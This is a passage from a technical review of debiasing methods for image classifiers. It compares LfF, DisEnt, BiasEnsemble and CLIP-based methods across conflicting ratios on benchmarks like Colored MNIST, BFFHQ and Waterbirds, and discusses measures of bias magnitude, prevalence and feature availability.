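| | 5% | 79.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 | 88.5 | 79.4 (EnD) |
| | 20% | 92.0 | 90.0 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 91.4 (EnD) |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 48.8 | 52.5 | 46.8 | 47.9 | 54.5 (ReBias) |
| | 1% | 57.3 | 60.7 | 58.0 | 63.1 | 63.0 (ReBias) |
| | 2% | 64.3 | 67.5 | 66.1 | 72.0 | 73.6 (ReBias) |
| | 5% | 80.3 | 69.4 | 78.9 | 73.4 | 85.0 (ReBias) |
| | 20% | 92.9 | 81.4 | 89.3 | 90.5 | 94.4 (ReBias) |
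| Waterbirds | 0.5% | 37.2 | 56.0 | 56.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 (SoftCon) |
| | 1% | 37.9 | 62.2 | 53.9 | 64.7 | 74.9 (SoftCon) |
| | 2% | 47.5 | 75.7 | 37.9 | 29.8 | 76.4 (SoftCon) |
| | 5% | 55.9 | 67.8 | 71.0 | 52.9 | 77.5 (SoftCon) |
| | 20% | 69.5 | 72.0 | 70.9 | 67.2 | 71.2 (LNL) |
| BAR | 1% | 64.8 | 65.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.1 (ReBias) |
| | 5% | 82.7 | 82.4 | 83.8 | 84.4 | 79.4 (ReBias) |
| | 20% | 90.5 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 91.0 | 89.0 (ReBias) |

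On Colored MNIST, LfF, DisEnt and BiasEnsemble score far higher than vanilla training at conflicting ratios up to 2%, and are still ahead at 5%. At 20%, vanilla training has the best score of all nine methods. Its lead over LfF is small but unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard deviations between runs are only 0.3 points for vanilla training and 0.7 for LfF. Its lead over BiasEnsemble is less certain, because BiasEnsemble's scores varied by 1.7 points.

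BFFHQ shows a larger reversal at a lower ratio. LfF leads vanilla training by 3 to 4 points at ratios up to 2%, then trails by 11 points at 5% and by almost 12 at 20%. Lee, Park and colleagues had earlier found a smaller reversal on a BFFHQ test set containing only conflicting faces. LfF scored 73.1% and vanilla training 69.0% at a ratio of 2%, but vanilla training led by 82.9% to 79.8% at 5%. The earlier study reported the best test accuracy reached during training, while the later one selected models differently. Since both found a reversal, it is less likely to result from one rule for selecting models, although the studies share a first author.

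The conflicting ratio at which the methods change rank also depends on the accuracy measure. By unbiased accuracy, LfF never leads vanilla training on BFFHQ. Even at 0.5%, LfF scores 73.1% and vanilla training 73.5%. At 1%, LfF gains 3 points on conflicting faces, but the published averages imply that it loses 13 points on aligned ones, with 86% correct compared with 99% for vanilla training.

The same thing happens on Waterbirds, where LfF has the higher conflicting accuracy and the lower unbiased accuracy at every ratio. At 2%, it classifies 76% of the conflicting birds correctly but only about 56% of the aligned ones. A network that does worse on the usual backgrounds than on the unusual ones has probably overcorrected. The Waterbirds scores are also erratic. DisEnt's score drops from 54% at a ratio of 1% to 38% at 2%, where its runs have a standard deviation of 32 points, and then rises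 to 71%.

SoftCon's impressive results on Waterbirds may have a trivial explanation. Its unbiased accuracy is between 77.7% and 78.0% at all five ratios, and its conflicting accuracy is close to that at the four lower ones. About 77% of the birds in the training set are landbirds. If the test set has a similar mix, a network that called every bird a landbird would score about 77% on both aligned and conflicting images, whatever the conflicting ratio. Lee, Lee and colleagues do not give accuracies for each kind of bird, so this is only a suspicion. Worst-group accuracy would have settled the question, because a network that gets every waterbird wrong would score 0% on it.

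The results on BAR show no clear reversal. The three methods that need no information about the shortcut score within 2 points of vanilla training at every ratio, and scores varied by about that much between runs.

No method has the highest bias-conflicting accuracy in all 18 combinations of dataset and ratio. Six of the nine methods, including vanilla training, lead in at least one. BiasEnsemble leads in six, four of them on Colored MNIST, and ReBias leads in four of the five BFFHQ comparisons. The methods that need labels or advance knowledge do better on BFFHQ and Waterbirds than on Colored MNIST.

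Using the same network for every method made the comparison uniform, but the network did not suit every method equally. ReBias relies on a second network that processes only small patches of an image, a design that suits convolutional networks. With the shared fully connected network, ReBias had an unbiased accuracy of 31.0% on Colored MNIST at a 1% conflicting ratio. Lee, Park and colleagues ran it with a convolutional network and obtained 82.8% at the same ratio, more than they measured for LfF. The low scores for ReBias on Colored MNIST are probably due more to the fully connected network than to the method.

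### Whether 20% still counts as biased

Lee, Lee and colleagues use the gap between aligned and conflicting accuracy under vanilla training to argue that a dataset with 20% conflicting samples is still biased, so a debiasing method still has something to correct.

| Dataset | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 72.9 | 55.8 | 36.8 | 20.1 | 7.3 |
| BFFHQ | 49.4 | 41.6 | 34.3 | 18.2 | 5.1 |
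| Waterbirds | 54.0 | 52.7 | 42.8 | 34.6 | 19.5 |
| BAR | not tested | 33.1 | not tested | 16.3 | 9.1 |

At 20% the gap was still between 5 and 20 points. They also compared how often the networks recognise a class with and without its usual attribute. The ratio of these two rates, which would be 1 if there were no difference, was 0.75 on Waterbirds at 20% and between 0.91 and 0.95 on the other datasets.

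This answers the objection for Colored MNIST, where the researchers assigned the colours and conflicting digits are no harder to read than aligned ones. The evidence is weaker for BAR, because a photograph of an action in an unusual place may also be harder to classify for other reasons. But even a gap of 5 points leaves room to improve conflicting accuracy, and LfF, DisEnt and BiasEnsemble all lowered it on BFFHQ.

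### How conflicting samples contaminate the auxiliary model

LfF, DisEnt and BiasEnsemble depend on the errors of an auxiliary model. More conflicting samples give the final classifier more to learn from, but the auxiliary model also learns the core feature from them and stops making those errors.

Nam and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They train the auxiliary model with a modified loss, generalised cross-entropy:

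$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label and $q$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $p^q$. With $q=0.7$, for example, a sample the model already classifies with 90% confidence keeps 93% of its usual influence, while one to which it gives a probability of 5% keeps only 12%. Since the model learns the spurious attribute first, conflicting samples start with low probabilities and have little influence. However, this protection weakens as training goes on. Once the model gets better at some of the conflicting samples, $p$ rises and so does their influence on the next updates.

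Lee, Park and colleagues measured how far LfF's auxiliary model falls short of full bias despite this loss, using a conflicting ratio of 1%. By the end of training, it classified 56% of the conflicting faces in BFFHQ correctly. On BAR, it classified 69% of the conflicting photographs correctly, compared with 70% for LfF's debiased network. An auxiliary model that differs so little from the final classifier gives little indication of which samples to emphasise. This may be why LfF gains so little over vanilla training on BAR.

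They also varied the auxiliary model's training data directly. The debiased network always trained on the full training set, in which 1% of samples were conflicting, while the auxiliary model trained on only part of it and used the ordinary loss. The table shows LfF's test accuracy in per cent. In Dogs & Cats, the task is to recognise the animal, and the spurious attribute is its colour.

| Aligned samples kept | Conflicting samples kept | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats |
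|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 58.5 | 62.1 | 53.1 |
| 100% | 60% | 73.9 | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| 100% | 20% | 81.6 | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| 60% | 20% | 75.8 | 75.9 | 63.9 |
| 20% | 20% | 63.2 | 69.1 | 60.8 |

Removing four fifths of the conflicting samples lowers the auxiliary model's ratio from 1% to about 0.2% and raises LfF's accuracy by 17 to 26 points. The debiased network's data do not change, so the improvement must come from better sample weights. The last two rows show that the auxiliary model also needs many aligned samples to learn the shortcut.

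This experiment required knowing which samples conflict. BiasEnsemble is meant to achieve the same effect without that knowledge. It briefly trains five biased models from different random starting points and removes a sample if at least three of them give its correct label a probability below 99%. At a conflicting ratio of 1%, the filter removed almost all conflicting samples from Colored MNIST but left 24% of those in BFFHQ and 51% of those in BAR.

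Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusing DeBias*, go further and train the auxiliary model without any real images. They first train a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on the biased dataset, then train the auxiliary model on generated images, which mostly show the typical attribute of each class. In their account, conflicting samples act like wrong labels while the auxiliary model is learning the shortcut, and the model memorises them within a few epochs (passes over the data). An auxiliary model trained only on generated images cannot memorise the real conflicting samples because it never sees them.

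A smaller auxiliary model can help too. Lee, Lee and colleagues replaced LfF's auxiliary ResNet-18 with a small fully connected network and kept everything else the same. On BFFHQ, LfF's conflicting accuracy rose from 60.7% to 66.6% and its unbiased accuracy from 73.4% to 80.5%. The small network recognised 57% of the conflicting validation faces, and ResNet-18 recognised 74%. That difference is weak evidence on its own, since the validation set had only 20 conflicting faces, but it fits the other results.

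### Why reweighting can hurt at higher ratios

A rough calculation shows how the problem grows with the conflicting ratio. Suppose the auxiliary model behaves like the vanilla network in the BFFHQ sweep, and its errors on test images are typical of its errors during training.

| | 0.5% conflicting | 20% conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting faces misclassified | 51% | 7% |
| Aligned faces misclassified | 1.9% | 2.0% |
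| Share of conflicting samples among all errors | 12% | 47% |
| Increase over their share of the data | about 24 times | about 2.4 times |

When conflicting samples make up 0.5% of the training set, the auxiliary model's errors include half of them, and their share of the errors is 24 times their share of the training set. At 20%, the auxiliary model classifies 93% of the conflicting samples correctly. Reweighting then gives these little weight, along with the aligned samples, and emphasizes faces of both kinds that are difficult for some other reason, so the final classifier in effect learns from a smaller and less typical dataset.

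LfF's scores on BFFHQ fit this explanation. At a 20% conflicting ratio, it got about 86% of the aligned faces and 81% of the conflicting ones right, while vanilla training scored 98% and 93%. LfF was about 12 points lower on both, which suggests that its weighting made the network worse at judging age in general. If it had only overcorrected for the shortcut, its conflicting accuracy should have gone up as its aligned accuracy went down.

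There is also less room to improve accuracy at a high ratio. With 9,000 conflicting digits in the training set, vanilla training already classifies 92% of conflicting test digits correctly. Small errors in the weights can then lower accuracy by more than the correct weights raise it. *SelecMix* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) points out that reweighting is also limited when conflicting samples are very scarce. Its method blends training images to create new conflicting examples.

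The contamination argument has gaps, however. The removal experiment used only a 1% ratio, so applying its result to 20% is an extrapolation. BiasEnsemble should also have prevented much of the damage, but the evidence that it does is mixed. In the comparison by Lee, Park and colleagues, LfF with BiasEnsemble reached 85.5% on BFFHQ at a 5% ratio, against 82.9% for vanilla training. In the later sweep, BiasEnsemble was 7 points behind vanilla training at the same ratio. Selecting models by their best test accuracy may have made the method look better in the first study. The filter may also fail more often at higher ratios, since its five biased models learn from the conflicting samples too.

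### Which ratios researchers report

Few papers would have shown the reversal on Colored MNIST, because most don't test conflicting ratios above 5%. Lee, Lee and colleagues checked four earlier method papers and found none that went higher. Nam and colleagues tested LfF at ratios up to 5%. The paper that introduced DisEnt also went up to 5% on Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 but used only 0.5% on BFFHQ. The ReBias and EnD papers stopped at 1% on Colored MNIST.

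Later papers mostly kept to this range. Hwang and colleagues used four ratios from 0.5% to 5% on Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, and 0.5% on BFFHQ. Even within this range, the advantage of debiasing shrinks on Colored MNIST. LfF scored 63.9% and vanilla training 35.7% at a ratio of 0.5%, but at 5% the scores were 89.4% and 82.1%. Results at these four ratios suggest that LfF helps less on weakly biased data, but not that it might do harm.

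*Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports results at conflicting ratios of 0.5%, 1% and 5% on Colored MNIST and 0.5% on BFFHQ. It also goes above the customary 5% on Multi-bias MNIST, with ratios of 10%, 20% and 30%. Each image in that dataset contains seven spurious attributes, such as a letter, a piece of clothing and their colours. Even at a ratio of 30%, each attribute agrees with the digit 70% of the time, so the seven together are still a strong clue. The bias at these ratios is therefore not weak in the way it would be with a single attribute at 20%.

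Some newer methods also rely on low ratios. Ciranni and colleagues expect their image generator to reproduce the shortcut when the correlation between the attribute and the label is about 0.95 or higher, which they describe as the usual assumption in debiasing research. With a weaker correlation, the generator would presumably produce more conflicting images, and the auxiliary model would learn from them.

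Some recent work tests even stronger bias. *BiasEdit* (2026) presents its main results at a ratio of 0%, where every training image is aligned. The method detects likely spurious attributes and edits images to create the missing conflicting samples. At this ratio, other methods often did worse than random guessing on conflicting test images.

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Debiasing* that research should move in the opposite direction, toward weaker bias. They note that the favoured combinations of label and attribute generally make up more than 95% of the data in the usual benchmarks. They found much weaker correlations in data not designed to be biased, including a large collection of web photographs and a set of risk scores for criminal defendants. They also report that methods with a biased auxiliary model depend on the strong bias of the benchmarks and fail on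 more realistic distributions. This supports the result at 20%, although they changed other properties of the data as well as the conflicting ratio.

### Newer results with pretrained models

The 2022 scores are now mainly of historical interest because, on three of the four datasets, they come from modest networks trained from random weights, whereas many classifiers today build on large pretrained models. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) report a newer sweep in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*. They used CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and text from the web, and left its weights unchanged. They then trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features, with or without a debiasing step in between.

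Mertia and colleagues compared several such steps. FairerCLIP requires a person to name the spurious attribute. RoboShot, PRISM and a simpler variant called PRISM-mini use a language model's suggestions of likely attributes and remove the corresponding directions from the features. Their own method starts from pairs of images that belong to different classes but have very similar CLIP features. Such pairs usually share a spurious attribute, in which case one image is aligned and the other conflicting. The method learns a linear transformation that pushes the two images in each pair apart.

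The table gives worst-group accuracy on BFFHQ in per cent.

| Debiasing step | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 | 82.8 | 87.6 | 92.0 |
| RoboShot | 56.0 | 67.6 | 78.8 | 88.4 |
| PRISM-mini | 57.2 | 72.8 | 79.6 | 88.8 |
| FairerCLIP | 42.4 | 53.2 | 88.8 | 92.0 |
| PRISM | 83.2 | 84.8 | 89.6 | 92.8 |
| Mertia and colleagues | 84.0 | 86.7 | 90.7 | 95.9 |

Even without debiasing, these scores are far higher than those from 2022. At a ratio of 1%, the vanilla ResNet-18 classified 57.3% of the conflicting faces correctly. The linear classifier on CLIP reached 82.8% even in its worst group. But the score still depends on the ratio despite pretraining, rising by 14 points as the ratio increases from 0.5% to 5%.

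PRISM's lead over the classifier without debiasing shrinks from about 5 points to less than 1 over this range, much as LfF's did on Colored MNIST. The method by Mertia and colleagues still leads by almost 4 points at 5%. It may keep more of its lead because extra conflicting samples give it more pairs to learn from but make a biased auxiliary model less useful.

A reversal does occur if the comparison includes methods that use no training images. PRISM and SEM, a method that modifies only the text side, can both classify an image by comparing its features with text descriptions of the classes. Used this way, they have worst-group accuracies on BFFHQ of 87.6% and 88.4% at every ratio, because neither learns from the biased dataset. Both are about 10 points ahead of the linear classifier without debiasing at a ratio of 0.5%, but that classifier reaches 92.0% at 5%. On BAR, it rises from 70.4%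 at 1% to 78.9% at 5%, while PRISM stays at 76.1%. A paper that reported only the lowest ratio would therefore recommend the text-based methods, even though ordinary training on the biased data is more accurate at 5%.

Mertia and colleagues test conflicting ratios only up to 5% and do not include LfF or other methods with a biased auxiliary model. Their results therefore do not show whether such methods would still do worse than ordinary training at 20% if they started from pretrained features.

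## Why the conflicting ratio does not fully describe bias strength

The sweeps by Lee, Lee and colleagues and by Mertia and colleagues treat bias strength as a single number, the conflicting ratio. Two versions of Colored MNIST built by Kuang and colleagues show that this number can mislead. In the first, each of the ten colours appears with its own digit 98% of the time, so 2% of the images conflict. In the second, only one colour has its own digit, again 98% of the time, and the other nine favour no digit. If all colours are equally common, only 0.2% of the images in the second set conflict, which would normally count as a much stronger bias. But vanilla training on the second set gave 85.2% accuracy on conflicting test images, compared with 48.5% for the first.

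### Four measures of the same correlation

Even for a single attribute, researchers disagree about what to measure. Kuang and colleagues found three measures in earlier work, including an entropy measure used by Nam and colleagues, and proposed a fourth. In the table, $y$ is the label and $a$ is a value of the spurious attribute.

| Measure | Formula | Question in the bird task |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute given label | $P(a \mid y)$ | What share of waterbirds are on water? |
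| Label given attribute | $P(y \mid a)$ | What share of birds on water are waterbirds? |
| Conditional entropy | $H(y \mid a)$ | How uncertain is the label once the background is known? |
| Divergence | $\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{P(y\mid a)}$ | How far does the background shift the label probabilities from their overall values? |

If all classes are equally common and every attribute value follows the correlation equally often, as in Colored MNIST, the first two measures are equal and all four rank datasets in the same order. The measures diverge on skewed data. Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs, mostly of landbirds.

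| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90 | 10 |
| Landbirds | 90 | 810 |

The conflicting ratio is 10%. The four measures give these values for the two backgrounds:

| Measure | Water | Land |
|---|---|---|
| Usual background, given the label | 90% | 90% |
| Usual label, given the background | 50% | 98.8% |
| Entropy of the label, given the background | 1.00 bit | 0.10 bits |
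| Divergence | 0.37 | 0.13 |

By the first measure, the two backgrounds are equally biased. By the second, land is far more biased than water, and by the divergence, water is more biased than land. The measures disagree because 90% of all the birds are landbirds. A land background raises the probability of a landbird only from 90% to 98.8%, while a water background raises the probability of a waterbird from 10% to 50%. Entropy is especially misleading here because seeing water raises the uncertainty about the label from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, even though it makes a waterbird five times as likely.

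Kuang and colleagues prefer the divergence because it takes the overall frequency of each label into account. The first two measures can be high without any correlation. If 90% of all photographs had a land background, finding 90% of landbirds on land would not show a correlation. Kuang and colleagues also want a separate value for each background, since an average over the whole attribute would hide the difference between water and land. Waterbirds has a milder form of this asymmetry. Each kind of bird appears on its usual background 95% of the time, but the group sizes imply that about 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds and about 98% of those on land are landbirds.

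The divergence is infinite for any attribute value that never occurs with one of the labels, even if the training set contains only three examples of that value. In natural data with many rare attributes, some of the highest divergences may therefore be due to chance in sampling.

### Magnitude, prevalence and neutral samples

Kuang and colleagues call the divergence for a single attribute value its bias magnitude. They then choose a threshold $\theta$, treat a value as biased if its magnitude exceeds $\theta$, and define bias prevalence as the share of samples that have a biased value:

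$$\text{prevalence}(\theta)=\sum_{a\,:\,\text{magnitude}(a)>\theta}P(a).$$

Samples without a biased value are bias-neutral. The division into aligned and conflicting samples leaves them out, because it assumes that every sample's attribute indicates some label. In the second version of Colored MNIST above, about 90% of the images are bias-neutral. Their colours do little to predict the digit, so a network has to learn the shapes. This probably explains why vanilla training did so well there despite the tiny conflicting ratio.

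The magnitude and prevalence of bias were both lower in COCO and COMPAS, two datasets that nobody had designed to be biased, than in the usual benchmarks. COCO is a large collection of photographs from the web, in which skateboards appear more often with men than with women. COMPAS contains a commercial algorithm's scores for convicted criminals' risk of reoffending, and these scores correlate with race. At a threshold of 0.1, the prevalence was 0.08 on COCO and 0.15 on COMPAS, compared with 1 on the benchmarks.

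These numbers depend on the threshold. In the table of 1,000 birds, both backgrounds count as biased at $\theta=0.1$ and the prevalence is 1, but at $\theta=0.2$ only the water background does and the prevalence is 0.18. The ordering seems less sensitive to the threshold, since COCO and COMPAS had a lower prevalence than the benchmarks at every threshold that Kuang and colleagues tried.

They also argue that low prevalence is what one should expect. Take a label and an attribute with two values each. Let $p$ be the share of samples with the first attribute value, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the amounts by which each attribute value raises the probability of its favoured label. The overall label frequencies are an average over the two attribute values, so the shifts have to balance:

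$$p\,s_1=(1-p)\,s_2.$$

If 5% of photographs contain a skateboard and its presence raises the probability of a man by 38 percentage points, its absence raises the probability of a woman by only 2. The skateboard is therefore a strong clue in a few photographs, and the rest are close to neutral. Kuang and colleagues prove that both attribute values can be strongly biased only if they are about as common as the labels they go with. Even then, if one value is very rare, the strength of the common value's bias approaches zero. Benchmark designers build their datasets to meet both conditions, but an attribute in natural data may be much rarer than any of the labels.

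### Debiasing on weak, rare or absent bias

Kuang and colleagues tested debiasing methods under such conditions by training them on four versions of Colored MNIST. The table gives bias-conflicting accuracy in per cent, with average accuracy on a balanced test set in brackets. The last column shows results with a repair described below. Each result is the mean of three runs.

| Training set | Colours with their own digit | How often the colour shows that digit | Vanilla | LfF | LfF with repair |
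|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, widespread bias | 10 | 98% | 48.5 (53.4) | 65.6 (64.6) | 66.9 (68.0) |
| Strong, rare bias | 1 | 98% | 85.2 (89.8) | 58.0 (63.3) | 90.5 (89.1) |
| Weak bias | 10 | 50% | 91.1 (91.7) | 68.4 (69.7) | 91.0 (91.2) |
| No bias | 0 | 10% | (94.1) | (70.2) | (93.2) |

LfF helped only in the first row, which resembles the usual benchmark. Even there, its accuracy on aligned digits fell from 99.6% to 57.2%. In the other three rows, it scored 22 to 27 points below vanilla training. DisEnt and the versions of LfF and DisEnt that use BiasEnsemble also scored below vanilla training with strong, rare bias and with weak bias, on both Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10. The gaps were smaller on Corrupted CIFAR-10. With weak bias, for example, LfF got 55.0% of the conflicting pictures right, compared with 62.5% for vanilla training.

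These losses may overstate the problem. Kuang and colleagues ran the older methods with the settings from their original papers, which were chosen for strongly biased data. Lee, Lee and colleagues chose settings separately for each ratio and found that LfF trailed vanilla training by only 2 points on Colored MNIST with 20% conflicting samples. The weak set has 50% conflicting samples, so a larger loss is plausible, but some of the 23 points may come from unsuitable settings.

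Kuang and colleagues attribute the failure to neutral samples. LfF's weights are reliable only if the auxiliary model learns nothing but the shortcut. Colour doesn't predict the labels of neutral samples, so when most samples are neutral, the auxiliary model lowers its loss on them by learning the digits. It then classifies them easily, so LfF gives them low weights, and the debiased network learns little from the samples that show the core feature most clearly.

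The results for the strong, rare bias fit this account. LfF's accuracy on neutral test images was 63.7%, compared with 90.3% for vanilla training, and LfF did give neutral samples low weights during training. LfF also generally improved as the researchers tied more of the ten colours to their own digits, which leaves fewer neutral samples. In the unbiased set, every sample is neutral, so the auxiliary model can learn only digits.

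However, this explanation does not cover the weak set, where each of the ten colours is paired with a digit and every sample is counted as aligned or conflicting. A likelier cause is the contamination described earlier, in which the auxiliary model learns the digits from the conflicting images that make up half of the training set. Kuang and colleagues modelled the weak set on COMPAS and describe it as low in both magnitude and prevalence, but its prevalence is low only at a high threshold. By their formula, each colour has a magnitude of 0.37, so at the 0.1 threshold used for COMPAS the prevalence is 1.

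A similar problem affects the set with strong, rare bias. Nearly all images of one digit have the same colour, so any other colour is evidence against that digit. If the colours are equally common, this gives the nine supposedly neutral colours a magnitude of 0.29. That is small compared with 3.2 for the tenth colour, so treating them as neutral is reasonable in practice. But at a threshold of 0.1 this set also has a prevalence of 1, so neither set reproduces the low prevalence measured on COCO and COMPAS.

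### Destroying the core feature

The proposed fix, Debias in Destruction (DiD), makes the core feature unusable for the auxiliary model. For most image tasks, Kuang and colleagues cut each picture into patches and shuffle them before the auxiliary model trains on it. This breaks up the shape of a digit or an object but leaves its colour or corruption visible. For text they shuffle the words, and for hair colour in CelebA they turn the photographs grey. The debiased network still trains on intact data. Since the auxiliary model can no longer learn the digits from neutral or conflicting samples, it performs poorly on them, and they keep high weights.

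On Colored MNIST, the repair removes almost all the damage. When bias is strong and rare, the repaired LfF scores higher than vanilla training on conflicting digits, 90.5% to 85.2%, with about the same average accuracy. When bias is weak or absent, it only matches vanilla training. The repair is less complete on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where patches still contain useful texture and colour. Without bias, vanilla training scored 67.9%, LfF 52.0% and the repaired LfF 57.3%. Someone who does not know whether a dataset is biased would still have done better with vanilla training.

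The repair is also sensitive to how it destroys the image. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with strong, rare bias, shuffling patches of 8 by 8 pixels raised LfF's average accuracy from 54.2% to 63.1%, but with patches of 2, 4 or 16 pixels it stayed between 53.7% and 55.4%. The researcher also needs some advance knowledge of what the core feature looks like in order to destroy it. For example, shuffling patches would be little use if the label were hair colour, because the colour would still be visible.

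Kuang and colleagues also applied the repair to JTT on three datasets of natural text or photographs. MultiNLI is the sentence-pair task in which negation accompanies contradiction. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic online comments, and the spurious attribute is mention of a demographic group. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Vanilla | JTT | JTT with repair | Group DRO |
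|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 76.4 | 73.0 | 75.7 | 78.7 |
| CivilComments | 50.9 | 59.5 | 65.9 | 80.2 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 45.6 | 73.1 | 81.6 | 91.5 |

The repair helps JTT on all three datasets, but on MultiNLI it does not quite offset the harm from JTT. That harm fits the argument about prevalence, since most sentences contain no negation word and are close to neutral. On the other two datasets, JTT was better than vanilla training even without the repair, so methods with a biased auxiliary model do not always fail on natural data.

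### How far COCO and COMPAS stand for real data

Two datasets can show that low prevalence occurs in real-world data, but not how common it is. Kuang and colleagues also plotted several other natural datasets. In Adult, which links race to income, and German Credit, which links age to creditworthiness, the distribution also differs from that of the benchmarks. But CelebA, with heavy make-up as the label and gender as the spurious attribute, has the same diagonal pattern as Waterbirds, with most samples in the groups that follow the correlation. This makes sense because men and women are both common in the dataset, as are faces with and without make-up.

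Prevalence also varies within a dataset, depending on which pair of attributes is measured. COCO contains many kinds of object besides skateboards, and each could be a label or a shortcut for some task. The 0.08 presumably reflects how few of the photographs contain a skateboard, and a more common object could give a much higher figure. Kuang and colleagues also did not train debiasing methods on COCO or COMPAS. They used these datasets as inspiration for the coloured digits and corrupted pictures, which only loosely reproduce the original distributions.

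Measuring one attribute at a time probably understates how much of a natural dataset is biased. Zhang, Fryer and colleagues, in *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks*, point out that real datasets often contain many correlated features, while debiasing research concentrates on the most prominent one. A photograph that is neutral with respect to skateboards may still contain a kitchen or a tie. If a dataset had ten unrelated spurious attributes, each with a prevalence of 0.08, about 57% of its samples would carry at least one biased value. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2025), in *BAdd*, report that existing methods do well on benchmarks with one artificially added bias but struggle with the multiple biases that occur naturally in established datasets. This supports the complaint that benchmarks are unrealistic, but for a reason other than low prevalence.

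A bias with low prevalence can still be harmful. Kuang and colleagues remark that models pick up the biases in natural datasets even though the magnitudes of these biases are surprisingly low. A rare attribute can lead to systematic errors for the few people who have it while barely changing the averages.

### How easily a network can learn the shortcut

All four measures and prevalence are calculated by counting labels and attributes, so they don't reflect what the images look like. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) makes this objection to another common measure, mutual information. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about the label from knowing the attribute. A classifier would have to rely on the background if the birds in a dataset were pure noise, but the correlation would do no harm if the backgrounds were noise instead. Mutual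 information is the same in both cases because the labels and attributes haven't changed.

The same problem appears in the digit and colour experiment by Nam and colleagues, where the correlation was identical in both directions but only colour, which is easier to learn, was a harmful shortcut. They call a bias malignant if training on biased data gives lower accuracy on unbiased test data than training on unbiased data does, and benign otherwise.

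Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate the two influences in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label in training, and its availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They generated data from two hidden numbers, a core feature $z_c$ and a shortcut $z_s$. The sign of each number gives the correct label with a chosen probability. They multiplied each number by a scale factor and placed it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input. A larger scale factor makes a feature more available without changing its predictivity.

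To measure reliance, they presented the trained model with $n=900$ combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$, spaced evenly over a grid, and compared its predictions with the sign of each feature:

$$R=\frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big|-\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right),$$

where $\hat y_i$ is 1 or 0 depending on the predicted class. $R$ is 1 for a model that follows only the shortcut and −1 for one that follows only the core feature. The shortcut bias is $R$ for the model minus $R$ for the ideal classifier, so a positive value means that the model relies on the shortcut more than the statistics of the data justify. Conflicting accuracy has no such correction.

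When both features predicted the label 90% of the time, deep networks relied more on the more available one. With a large enough difference in scale, they still relied too heavily on a shortcut that was right only 85% of the time. The bias increased with network depth and was small in linear models. For a two-layer ReLU network, Hermann and colleagues derive that the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $\alpha\mu$, where $\alpha$ is the feature's scale and $\mu$ is its average distance from zero in each class. Predictivities of 90% and 85% correspond to $\mu=1.28$ and $\mu=1.04$, so the less predictive feature needs a scale only about 1.24 times as large to have more influence. The proof relies on several approximations, and the difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative, so the proof is better evidence for which feature has more influence than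 for how much more it has.

The same effect occurs in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and ResNet-18 favoured the circle when it was larger, even if its colour was less predictive. They also trained ResNet-18 on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird was 99% predictive. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on conflicting images fell much faster than it would for an ideal classifier. The small training set of 1,200 images could explain part of this difference, since the ideal classifier is not limited by training set size.

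Their next experiment is more convincing because it changed the images while keeping the background correlation fixed. Accuracy on conflicting images rose when the researchers enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background or turned the background grey. A network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also responded to such changes. Two datasets with the same conflicting ratio can therefore produce different conflicting accuracies because the birds are larger in one of them. Image differences may also explain results on Colored MNIST, where vanilla training at a 2% ratio scored 48.5% in experiments by Kuang and colleagues and 63.1% in those by Lee, Lee and colleagues. Kuang and colleagues coloured the background instead of the digit, which spreads the colour over more of the image, but training settings could also account for the difference.

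Recent theory also suggests that bias strength depends on more than the conflicting ratio. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* uses separate quantities for the strength of the correlation and the simplicity of the spurious feature. Correlation strength depends on how much the spurious feature still varies once the core feature is known, while simplicity depends on how much the spurious feature varies along its main direction. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a core feature that is hard to learn because the label depends on whether two inputs agree, and neither input is informative alone. Earlier work showed that a two-layer network can learn this rule from a number of samples roughly proportional to the number of inputs. That many samples are no longer enough when the data contains a simple linear shortcut.

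Predictivity and availability are easy to separate in generated data but harder to separate in a network trained on real images. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied a shortcut's correlation with the label and found that availability was higher when the correlation was stronger. Lowering the conflicting ratio may therefore change both predictivity and availability. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* measures a dataset's difficulty from the behaviour of trained models, so it does not need to separate the two.

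## Comparing methods across bias strengths and datasets

In the sweep by Lee, Lee and colleagues, LfF did much better than vanilla training on Colored MNIST at low conflicting ratios and slightly worse at 20%. Anyone deciding whether to use LfF has to combine the five results, and the choice of summary affects which ratio looks most favourable and how serious the loss at 20% looks.

### Absolute and relative gains

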